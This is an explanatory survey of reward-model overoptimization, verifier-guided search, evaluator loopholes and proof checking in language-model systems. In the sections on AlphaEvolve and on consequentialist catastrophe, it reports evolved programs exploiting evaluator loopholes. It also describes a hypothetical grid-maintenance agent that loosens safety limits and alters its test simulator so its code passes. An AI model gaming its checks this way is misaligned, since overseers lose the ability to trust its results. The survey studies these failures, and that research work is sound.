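Kwa and colleagues prove that more optimization keeps increasing quality if errors in the learned reward are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They therefore think the decline Gao and colleagues measured came from errors that were related to quality.

In one of their examples, the score is right on average at every level of quality, but it has large random errors on mediocre replies and none on the others. Almost all very high scores then go to mediocre replies, so strong selection passes over the best ones. Similarly, unsafe drafts came to dominate in the simulation by Wachi and colleagues because their scores varied more.

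Independent errors in a reward model can waste the effort of search, but a systematic error, where raising the score eventually lowers quality, can make the replies worse than if the system had not searched at all. Suppose a reward model adds a point for every paragraph, while readers value the first few paragraphs and find each later one more tiresome than the last. Choosing replies with higher scores improves the replies at first, then makes them worse, and eventually makes them worse than the policy's ordinary replies.

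### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons in a single stage, making the preferred reply in each pair more likely, relative to the original policy, and the other reply less likely. This training implicitly defines a reward, since a reply counts as good to the extent that its probability has risen.

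*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarizing Reddit posts. The models had 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged whether their summaries beat those written by people. As the allowed KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. Models with a loose KL limit often did best after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, though a curve of the form used for best-of-n fit about equally well.

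Model size mattered more here than policy size did in the earlier result. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it and showed little or no decline with one of the three methods. In DPO, the same network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues had found that larger proxy reward models reached higher gold rewards, which may explain much of the difference.

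Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to comparisons that do not fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, and people have compared only the first two, preferring each one once. DPO's training objective requires the first two to be equally likely relative to the original policy, but it does not constrain the third. A policy that splits its probability between the first two satisfies the objective perfectly, and so does one that nearly always gives the third. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible replies, so training can shift probability towards many replies of unknown quality.

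### How much preference data can support

More comparisons should help, but Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence.

If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a method that stays within a divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K) on average. This is why the square root of the divergence is a natural scale for the curves.

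The other ceiling comes from the limited information in the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and in this model they give no information about any others. At best, the data can be used to find the best of those 2M replies, which is only about σ√(2 log 2M) better than average. The ceiling is lower still if many of the replies don't suit the prompt. The ceiling rises very slowly with M, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only about 40%.

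Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 drafts and found the value of n that gave the highest average gold reward.

The square root of log M accounted for 97–99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels always agreed with the gold reward model, and about 95–96% when random noise reversed a third of the labels. Growth proportional to M or its square root fit much worse. Plain log M fit almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form is less certain than the general pattern of diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or full policy training.

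The theory predicts that quality levels off, rather than falls, once the divergence exceeds what the data can support. It assumes a calibrated score that gives an average rating to any reply the data provide no information about, so further search is harmless. A neural network trained on the same comparisons will instead rate an unfamiliar reply by the patterns it has learned, and that rating may be far too high.

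A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set also poorly predicts how it will behave when a policy is optimized against it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied language models that judge which of two short stories is better. They used a 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, as the gold standard. They trained smaller judges to predict its choices, then used those judges to train policies that wrote stories.

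Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before each verdict, and others gave their verdict immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that didn't write out their reasoning produced policies with higher gold ratings.

One policy trained by a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 on an Elo scale, which derives ratings from wins and losses. Its rating then fell to 501 as training continued. By then, a policy trained by the original version of the same judge, which had not been trained to judge stories, was slightly ahead at 542.

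The two kinds of judge also had different training, so reasoning may not be the cause. The ranking might differ under best-of-n. But the test set contained only stories written by people, while training kept shifting the policy towards new stories that the judge preferred, so a judge's accuracy on the test set may not carry over to the policy's stories.

### Catastrophe from a fixed objective

In these experiments, the worst result of overoptimization is a bad reply. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider what could happen if an extremely capable agent maximized an imperfect score over outcomes in the world. Aouad and colleagues describe their model as close to that of Marklund and colleagues.

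In the model, a designer gives the agent a score that contains limited information about which outcomes are good. The agent knows what every plan would lead to and carries out the plan with the highest expected score. Marklund and colleagues call its performance catastrophic if the true value falls below a safety threshold, which is no higher than what an agent could achieve without any knowledge.

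Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An incompetent agent would do little harm because its changes would rarely pass review. A very capable agent, scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests, might loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns. It could then alter the simulator so that its code still passed the tests.

The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information that a safe score must contain. This minimum is the product of two factors: one that grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, and one divided by the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If that probability is tiny, a score that identifies only one safe outcome is almost useless, so the score must in effect list many alternatives.

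Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the designer wants the agent to reach a safe one at least half the time. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the simplest version of the theorem requires about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. If the chance is one in a trillion, it requires half a terabyte.

These large numbers depend on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, however similar. Real reward models do generalize. For example, the proxies that Aouad and colleagues trained improved the choice of replies to prompts that weren't in the training data.

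Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but knowing one group's value still doesn't help predict another's. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes will tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is plausible for small groups of nearly identical outcomes, but a broad group, such as all futures in which the grid keeps running with its safety limits intact, will almost always include something attainable. The second factor then shrinks to about 1, and the theorem no longer requires an enormous amount of information. How far a learned score can be pursued therefore depends largely on whether it can represent such broad groups correctly, even for outcomes unlike any in its training data.

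The theorem also assumes a perfect maximizer, and best-of-n is far weaker. If a policy proposes a catastrophic action once in a billion drafts, best-of-100 can select one at most once in 10 million decisions, however highly the reward scores it. This protection shrinks as n grows, and it is weak if the policy often proposes such actions. The assumption that an agent is safe before it optimizes may also fail here, since a trained policy already encodes a lot of information about the world.

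The designer in the model can't correct the score after seeing what the agent does. Marklund and colleagues suggest that continual feedback could reduce the risk, but they leave the conditions for this to future work.

They do prove that limited optimization can help. However little information a designer can provide, some score and some degree of optimization will do better than acting without knowledge, as long as the plans available to an ignorant agent sometimes differ in value. This matches the rising part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. But the proof only establishes that such a score exists, so a designer can't use it to work out how much optimization a particular reward model can take before quality falls.

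## Searching against verifiers, step-by-step graders and tests

In mathematics and programming, where answers are usually right or wrong, a system can search for an answer that passes a check, such as a set of tests, a trained model or a program that verifies formal proofs. How well the search corrects the policy's mistakes depends mostly on how often wrong answers pass the check.

### Sampling until an answer passes

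The simplest method draws answers from the policy one at a time and outputs the first one that the verifier accepts. Suppose a share p of the policy's drafts for a question is correct, and the verifier accepts all of these. It also accepts each wrong draft with probability f. On any one attempt, the system then accepts a correct draft with probability p and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. The first accepted answer is therefore correct with probability

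p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of drafts doesn't appear in this formula because a rejection doesn't change the chances on the next draft. The table uses a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong drafts.

| Share of drafts correct | Accepted answers correct | Average drafts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 69% | 6.9 |
| 1% | 17% | 17 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 20 |

The verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 1/f, which is 20 here. If the policy is right half the time, the odds rise from 1:1 to 20:1, and about 95% of accepted answers are correct. If it is right once in 100 drafts, the odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, and most accepted answers are still wrong.

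This search always corrects some of the policy's errors. At p = 10%, it cuts wrong outputs from 90% to 31%. But a system that drew one draft and gave no answer if the verifier rejected it would answer wrongly only 4.5% of the time. Unlimited retries raise this to 31% because they replace each non-answer with an answer, and nearly a third of those answers are wrong.

Rejecting correct drafts does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If the verifier never accepts a wrong draft, false rejections only make the search take longer. Otherwise, they also make the accepted answers less reliable. For example, if 10% of drafts are correct and the verifier accepts 5% of the wrong ones, rejecting half of the correct drafts reduces the share of accepted answers that are correct from 69% to 53%.

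### Unit tests

Unit tests run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so a wrong program can pass if the tests don't cover its mistake. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how much this matters on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks for which other researchers had later written many additional tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine whether a program was correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP.

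One task asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a function that also dropped decimals, turning 2.5 into 2. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the function passed. Other programs that passed the original tests failed on an empty list or were too slow on large inputs.

Passing programs from less capable models were more often wrong. For many of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they can't match GPT-4o by sampling, however many drafts they write. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile code. The formula gives the same pattern even if every model's wrong programs pass equally often, since a weaker model has a lower p. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, which made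 up 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis.

A developer who used the same tests to choose programs and to grade them would have missed the problem, because every accepted program passes those tests. The wrong programs that passed also tended to be less readable. For example, they broke requested naming rules more often than correct programs did, although no test measured this.

#### Why the hardest questions fare worst

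Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks. The easy ones soon get an accepted answer, so later drafts go mostly to the hard ones, where accepted answers are least reliable. Stroebl and colleagues estimated that for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, about 58% of HumanEval tasks were easy, with 87% of drafts correct, and the rest were hard, with 13% correct. They also estimated that a quarter of wrong drafts passed the tests. At those rates, a program that passes the tests is correct 96% of the time on easy tasks and 37% of the time on hard ones.

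| Drafts allowed | Tasks with a correct program | Tasks with a wrong program | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 21% |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 27% |
| 10 | 71% | 28% | 28% |

Going from two drafts to ten adds correct programs for 7% of tasks and wrong ones for 11%. On the hard tasks, each further attempt does more harm than good on average if the harm from a wrong program is more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a correct one. If the harm and benefit are equal, the best limit in this example is two drafts.

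Stroebl and colleagues found similar limits when they replayed the models' actual programs in random order. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of drafts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested, even with no penalty for computation. With a high enough penalty for wrong programs, the best number for some models was zero. The share of wrong programs rose much more slowly for the Code Llama models than for Llama 3.1 70B, and they found no clear reason for this.

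People wrote the tests in these experiments. A deployed coding system would often need a language model to write them, which could introduce errors, including tests that reject correct programs.

### Ranking solutions with a trained verifier

Many mathematics problems have no tests to run, since the answer is unknown when the system needs it. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI addressed this by training a verifier on problems with known answers. They collected 8,500 school-level problems that take between two and eight steps of arithmetic. They trained a version of GPT-3 briefly on 7,500 of them and had it write 100 solutions to each. They labeled a solution correct if its final answer was right, then trained a second model, the verifier, on these labels to predict the probability that a solution is correct.

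For each new problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and output the one that the verifier rated highest. When the solution-writing model and the verifier each had 6 billion parameters, this method slightly outperformed a single attempt by a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 trained on the same problems. Search therefore corrected many of the smaller model's errors.

Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier eventually outweighs the benefits of search. If the search instead accepted the first solution that passed a fixed check, generating more solutions would not cause this decline on any single problem. The decline comes from ranking the solutions, and it is the same overoptimization that occurs with reward models trained on preferences.

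Some of the verifier's errors probably came from its training labels, which marked a solution as correct if it reached the right number, even through faulty reasoning. The researchers also suggest that verifiers often relied on coarse heuristics instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly, because pairing a large solution-writing model with a small verifier worked much better than the reverse.

Letting several of the top-rated solutions vote on the final answer reduced the problem. With 100 solutions, voting among the top three to five worked best, and with 3,200, voting among about the top 30 did. Voting helps because a wrong solution that the verifier rates too highly can't win unless other highly rated solutions share its answer.

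How long the policy was trained also affected what search could achieve. The 6-billion-parameter model's single answers kept improving with more training, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell sharply after the first few passes through the data. The model had become overconfident, and its attempts covered fewer different solutions. Cobbe and colleagues therefore stopped training after two passes.

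### Grading each step

A verifier can also grade an incomplete solution. Snell and colleagues trained such a grader, called a process reward model, for PaLM 2, a Google language model. To label a partial solution, they had PaLM 2 finish it several times and recorded how often the final answer was right. The grader learned to predict this frequency, so it is a value function for PaLM 2's own policy.

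Snell and colleagues first trained a grader on a published set of step-by-step labels from human workers, but it was easy to exploit, even with best-of-n. The labels were for GPT-4's solutions, and the researchers suspect that PaLM 2's solutions were too different from GPT-4's for the grader to judge reliably.

Beam search uses the grades to decide which partial solutions to continue. In a typical configuration:

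1. The policy writes 16 possible first steps.
2. The grader scores each step, and the search keeps the best four.
3. The policy writes four continuations of each, which gives 16 partial solutions again.
4. The search repeats the scoring and the continuation until the solutions are complete or it reaches 40 rounds.

Beam search optimizes the grader's score much harder than best-of-n does for the same amount of generated text. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the search writes four versions of each step and keeps one. This takes about as much text as four complete solutions. Best-of-4 can make any particular solution at most four times as likely as under the policy, while beam search can multiply its probability by up to four at every step, or by up to 4^10 (about a million) overall. A correct solution that the policy would almost never complete can then become common, but so can a strange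 one that the grader overrates at every step.

Snell and colleagues compared the methods on 500 competition problems for high-school students, with budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search was well ahead of best-of-n with small budgets but often fell behind it with large ones. A stronger form of search, which simulated up to three further steps before grading each candidate, generally did worst for the same amount of computation.

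The researchers then divided the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often PaLM 2 solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew from 4 to 256, while best-of-n did not. On the next two levels, beam search consistently did better than best-of-n. No method made much progress on the hardest problems.

Some of the solutions the search chose ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. The grader evidently overrated both. Snell and colleagues argue that on easy problems the policy already finds correct solutions and the grader mostly recognizes them, so stronger search mainly amplifies the irrelevant features the grader has learned to reward. On harder problems, the policy rarely completes a correct solution without guidance, so steering it helps more than the grader's errors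 hurt.

Accuracy falls with difficulty both here and in the arithmetic of false acceptances, in which harder questions always have less reliable answers. But here the losses from heavier search were on the easy problems, where it replaced correct solutions that lighter search would have chosen.

A verifier can also preserve correct answers that the policy would otherwise revise into wrong ones. Snell and colleagues trained a version of PaLM 2 to revise its previous attempts, using sequences of wrong answers that ended in a correct one. When an attempt was already correct, the next revision made it wrong about 38% of the time. They therefore used a verifier or a vote to choose among all the attempts instead of taking the last.

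#### Later comparisons

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also reports that the best form of search varies, depending strongly on the policy, the step grader and the difficulty of the problem. With a well-chosen search method, a model of 1 billion parameters scored higher than one of 405 billion on the same 500 problems that Snell and colleagues used. This is consistent with the ceiling in the coding experiments, which applies when too many wrong answers pass the check and rises with a better grader or easier problems.

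*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods on eight open models with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters. No method was best in every case, but for a given type of model, the best achievable accuracy always rose with the amount of computation. Because this result covers only the best method at each budget, the accuracy of any one method, such as beam search on easy problems, could still fall as computation increases.

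### Programs that exploit their evaluator

In the experiments so far, search only chose among solutions or steps that a policy wrote without seeing the score. An evolutionary search also builds new proposals from the ones that scored best. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, keeps a collection of computer programs, and a language model rewrites some of the better ones to produce new candidates. An evaluator, usually a short program that the user writes, runs and scores each candidate, and the next round builds on the high scorers.

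In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. Most involved finding an object, such as a set of points or a function, that makes some quantity as large or small as possible. The programs it evolved were usually search methods themselves. Each had a fixed amount of time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and could test millions of candidates. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most problems and improved on several.

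It also produced what the researchers call a "cheating phenomenon", in which high scores came from loopholes in the evaluator. One loophole arose when the evaluator checked only finitely many points for a condition that must hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative and the evaluator tests it at 1,000 points, a function that dips below zero only between those points passes, and may score better than any valid function. In other cases, the evaluator relied on answers from a cheap language model, whose mistakes the search exploited.

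A search that tests millions of candidates and builds on whatever scores well is likely to find such loopholes, though they may never matter when a person proposes a few sensible functions. Each successful exploit then becomes a starting point for others, so the flaw spreads through the collection of programs.

Later uses of AlphaEvolve ran into similar problems. The 2026 study *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* describes an attempt to find a formula that measures progress in a procedure for simplifying singular points of geometric shapes. In the first few runs, some formulas used information that revealed how long the procedure had been running, such as the number of new geometric components it had created. Such a formula can show progress at every step even if the shape isn't becoming simpler. The researchers traced some apparently perfect scores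 to weak tests or scoring defects.

Evaluators can also contain ordinary programming errors. *CORAL* (2026), which describes a system in which several AI agents evolve programs together, reports several errors found in a public set of optimization tasks before the experiments began. One task was to schedule database transactions so that they finished quickly without conflicting. Its evaluator rewarded speed but gave even invalid schedules a positive score, so a fast schedule that ignored the conflicts could have won. Another evaluator skipped any test case on which a program crashed or ran out of time. The research team corrected these errors and published the fixes.

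#### Guidance and strictness

A strict pass-or-fail evaluator would close some loopholes but give the search little guidance, because when every candidate fails, the scores give no basis for choosing which one to build on. One of Georgiev and colleagues' problems asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch each other. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better than the more obvious count of touching pairs, because it also rewarded arrangements that came closer to a solution. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that without a smooth, carefully shaped score, this kind of search tends to stall or exploit loopholes.

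Designers can guide the search with a smooth score and then apply an exact check to the result. Georgiev and colleagues did this for a problem about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions by testing it on many particular cases. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, wrote a proof that the construction works in general, and AlphaProof translated the proof into a form that a computer could check. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

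### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker is the strictest verifier in common use. In Lean, the best-known one, a user writes a theorem and its proof in a programming language, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If f is zero, the formula gives 100% for any p above zero. Accepted proofs from a policy that succeeds once in a million attempts are then as trustworthy as those from a policy that always succeeds, although finding them takes far more computation.

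Lean's core is a program, so f is not exactly zero. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, which is a bug that lets it accept an invalid proof. Heavy search against the checker could in principle find such a bug, as AlphaEvolve found gaps in its evaluators.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model on October 6, 2026, covering 372 problems, gives some idea of what proof checking adds. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

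This is expected if proof checking works, since Lean would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign. But it is weak evidence on its own, because all three withdrawals resulted from a single mistake, and a randomly placed mistake would have had a 55% chance of being in a manuscript without code.

#### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

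This mistake would do no harm, because nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes are dangerous when they make a statement true but easier to prove than the intended one. Proof search selects for these mistakes, and the false-acceptance formula shows how strongly. Suppose that 1% of the formal versions of a list of open problems are accidentally trivial, and that a system proves all the trivial ones. If it also proves 5% of the correctly stated problems, about 17% of its successes are spurious, even though the checker has made no error. If it proves only 0.5% of them, the share rises to 67%.

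The remedy is to read the statement, which can be a lot of work. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions that give the statement its meaning are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully, and it calls the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable for this theorem, since an error in the definitions would probably have left the list incomplete and made the statement impossible to prove.

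Lean code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. The gap is narrower for OpenAI's December 2026 disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to settle the conjecture. The accompanying manuscripts also argue that there are infinitely many, which the checked theorem does not cover.

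## Searching for the policy's most probable or most frequent answer

A test or a proof checker can reject an answer that the policy strongly favors. Many questions have no such check, so some systems use the policy itself to choose an answer. They search for the policy's most probable output or for the most frequent answer among its samples.

This kind of search uses no information that the policy lacks, so it can only strengthen the policy's existing preferences. Suppose a policy gives one answer 60% of the time and a different answer 40% of the time. A common way to sharpen this distribution is to raise each probability to a power α and rescale the results to add up to 100%. With α = 4, the split becomes about 84–16. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is right, so accuracy rises from 60% to 84% if the favored answer is right and falls from 40% to 16% if it is wrong.

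According to *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026), as α rises, the frequency of any feature of a policy's outputs changes at a rate equal to the covariance between that feature and the output's log-probability. A flaw therefore becomes more common if outputs with the flaw tend to be more probable. This matches the covariance rule for best-of-n, with the policy's log-probability in place of a reward model's score.

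### Beam search in translation

A neural translation model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words. Greedy search takes the most probable word at each step, so it can miss a more probable translation that starts with a less probable word. Beam search instead keeps several partial translations at each step, and the number it keeps is the beam's width. Snell and colleagues guided beam search with a step grader, but here the score is the policy's own probability.

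A wider beam usually finds more probable translations. In older statistical systems, it usually found better ones too, but Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that this no longer held for neural systems. In almost all of the eight language pairs they tested, quality peaked and then fell as the beam widened. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Quality fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. Adjusting the score for length moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in most cases, but quality still fell at greater widths.

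Wider beams also amplified a flaw that models had learned from bad data. Some training examples for translation contain a copy of the original sentence instead of a translation. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), such copies made up 2.6% of an English-to-French model's outputs with greedy search and 3.5% with a beam of 20. The researchers also added copies to the training data of an English-to-German model. At a noise level of 10%, accuracy more than halved for every method except greedy search. With clean training data, wider beams improved the translations.

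### The empty translation

Even a wide beam search examines only a tiny fraction of the possible translations. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a program that always finds the model's most probable translation. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so the program drops a partial translation once it becomes less probable than the best complete one found so far. Stahlberg and Byrne ran it on 2,169 English sentences and measured the German output with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

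| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 74% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 58% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 52% |

For about half the sentences, the model's single most probable output was an empty translation. Suppose, for example, that a good translation has 20 words, each with a probability of 0.7. Its total probability is 0.7^20, or about 0.0008. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping before the first word, the empty translation is more probable than the good one. The problem is worse for longer sentences, and the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words).

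Ordinary sampling from this invented policy would give an empty translation once in 1,000 attempts, and best-of-16 could raise that rate to 1.6% at most. Exact search gives one every time. Unlike best-of-n, exact search has no cap on how much it can increase an output's frequency, so it can return the same output every time even if sampling very rarely produces it.

The weakness of beam search therefore hid a flaw in the model. A developer who looked only at translations from a beam of 10 would have seen no empty ones. A better policy reduced the flaw but did not remove it. Stahlberg and Byrne's strongest model scored 31.7 with beam search, but its most probable output was still empty for 26% of sentences.

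Banning very short outputs didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the original, many were still only 30–50% as long. When they instead gave the program outside information, the length of the human translation, exact search scored slightly higher than beam search on a subset of the sentences (37.9 against 37.0).

A bonus for each word is more practical, since it doesn't require a human translation of the sentence. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered a Russian-to-English system's score by more than 20 BLEU points, and 37% of its outputs were empty. A tuned bonus recovered 22 points at the larger width. The problem may be milder in newer systems. *Salute the Classic* (2024) reports that when a large language model did the translating, wider beams slightly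 increased the overlap with human translations and had little effect on how well the meaning matched.

### What beam search favors

Beam search works surprisingly well given that the most probable translation is often empty. In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) argue that beam search in effect maximizes a different score, the log-probability of the text minus a weighted penalty. For greedy search, the penalty is the sum, over all the words, of the squared difference between the chosen word's surprisal (its negative log-probability) and that of the most probable word at that step. They prove that maximizing this score gives the same result as greedy search when the penalty's weight is very large, and that a version for sets of texts gives beam search.

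In the invented example, the empty translation has a total surprisal of 6.9 nats and the good 20-word translation has 7.1. The empty translation's surprisal all falls in one step, while the good translation averages about 0.36 nats per word. Even a small penalty on such concentrated surprisal makes the good translation score higher.

Meister and colleagues connect beam search's success to a theory in cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly across a sentence. For example, the optional "that" in "the family that you cook for" helps spread information by signaling a new clause before its content arrives. On this view, beam search works partly because it favors text with this evenness.

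They tested the idea by adding such penalties to the score. On English-to-French translation, ordinary beam search fell from 36.4 BLEU at a width of 5 to 14.7 at a width of 500, while the best penalized version stayed above 36. This is good evidence that the score was at fault rather than the amount of search. It is weaker evidence for the theory about human preferences, since any penalty on a single very improbable choice would block empty translations.

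### Majority voting

An answer can be much more probable than any single text that contains it. A correct answer to a mathematics problem may appear at the end of thousands of different solutions, each improbable. Majority voting in effect adds up their probabilities by sampling many solutions and outputting the most frequent final answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) credits this method, also called self-consistency, to Wang and colleagues (2022).

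Suppose 40% of a policy's samples give the correct answer. In one case, twelve wrong answers get 5% each. In another, one wrong answer gets 45% and three others get 5% each. The table shows how often the vote is right, with ties broken at random.

| Samples | Wrong answers scattered | 45% share one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 85% | 43% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 29% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 4% |

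A correct answer can win with well under half the votes if the errors are scattered. If one wrong answer is even slightly more common than the right one, enough votes make the error nearly certain. Even then, ten votes help a little because they remove the stray answers. Voting removes variance and leaves bias, and the balance between the two can change as models reason for longer.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version for votes that are either right or wrong. As the number of votes grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of situations in which each vote is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding votes can't reduce the error below that share.

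Average accuracy can hide this effect. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, on 198 hard science questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. On the worst question, that chance fell by 47 percentage points. The averages still rose because large gains on a minority of questions outweighed the losses.

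Reasoning before answering makes errors less frequent but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested each of two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. On all five test sets, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on 500 competition mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. This makes voting less useful on questions where errors are common. But reasoning also made such questions rarer. On average, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. On the mathematics problems, voting closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy, with or without reasoning.

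### Sharper sampling for reasoning

Moderate sharpening can help language models reason, though the translation results might suggest that searching for probable text is a bad idea. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) used power sampling, which raises the probabilities of whole texts to the power α. The more common method, lowering the temperature, sharpens the probabilities of each next word separately.

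In a small example adapted from theirs, the first word A leads to a single text with a probability of 40%, while B leads to three texts with 20% each. With α = 2, lowering the temperature cuts the chance of starting with A from 40% to 31%, because B is the more probable first word. Power sampling raises it to 57%, because A leads to the most probable complete text.

Calculating these probabilities for every possible text would take far too long, so Karan and Du used an approximate method. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It keeps or rejects the rewrite using a rule that favors more probable text. After ten attempts, it adds the next block. The method needs no training or verifier, but it generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

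| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Phi-3.5-mini, programming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 50% | 21% |
| Low temperature | 69% | 59% |
| Power sampling | 75% | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 79% | 13% |

Low temperature alone accounts for most of the gain in both columns. These models evidently gave correct solutions higher probability than many of their mistakes, but ordinary sampling often missed the correct solutions. Mathematics accuracy was highest at α = 4, so maximizing probability outright wasn't the best choice here either.

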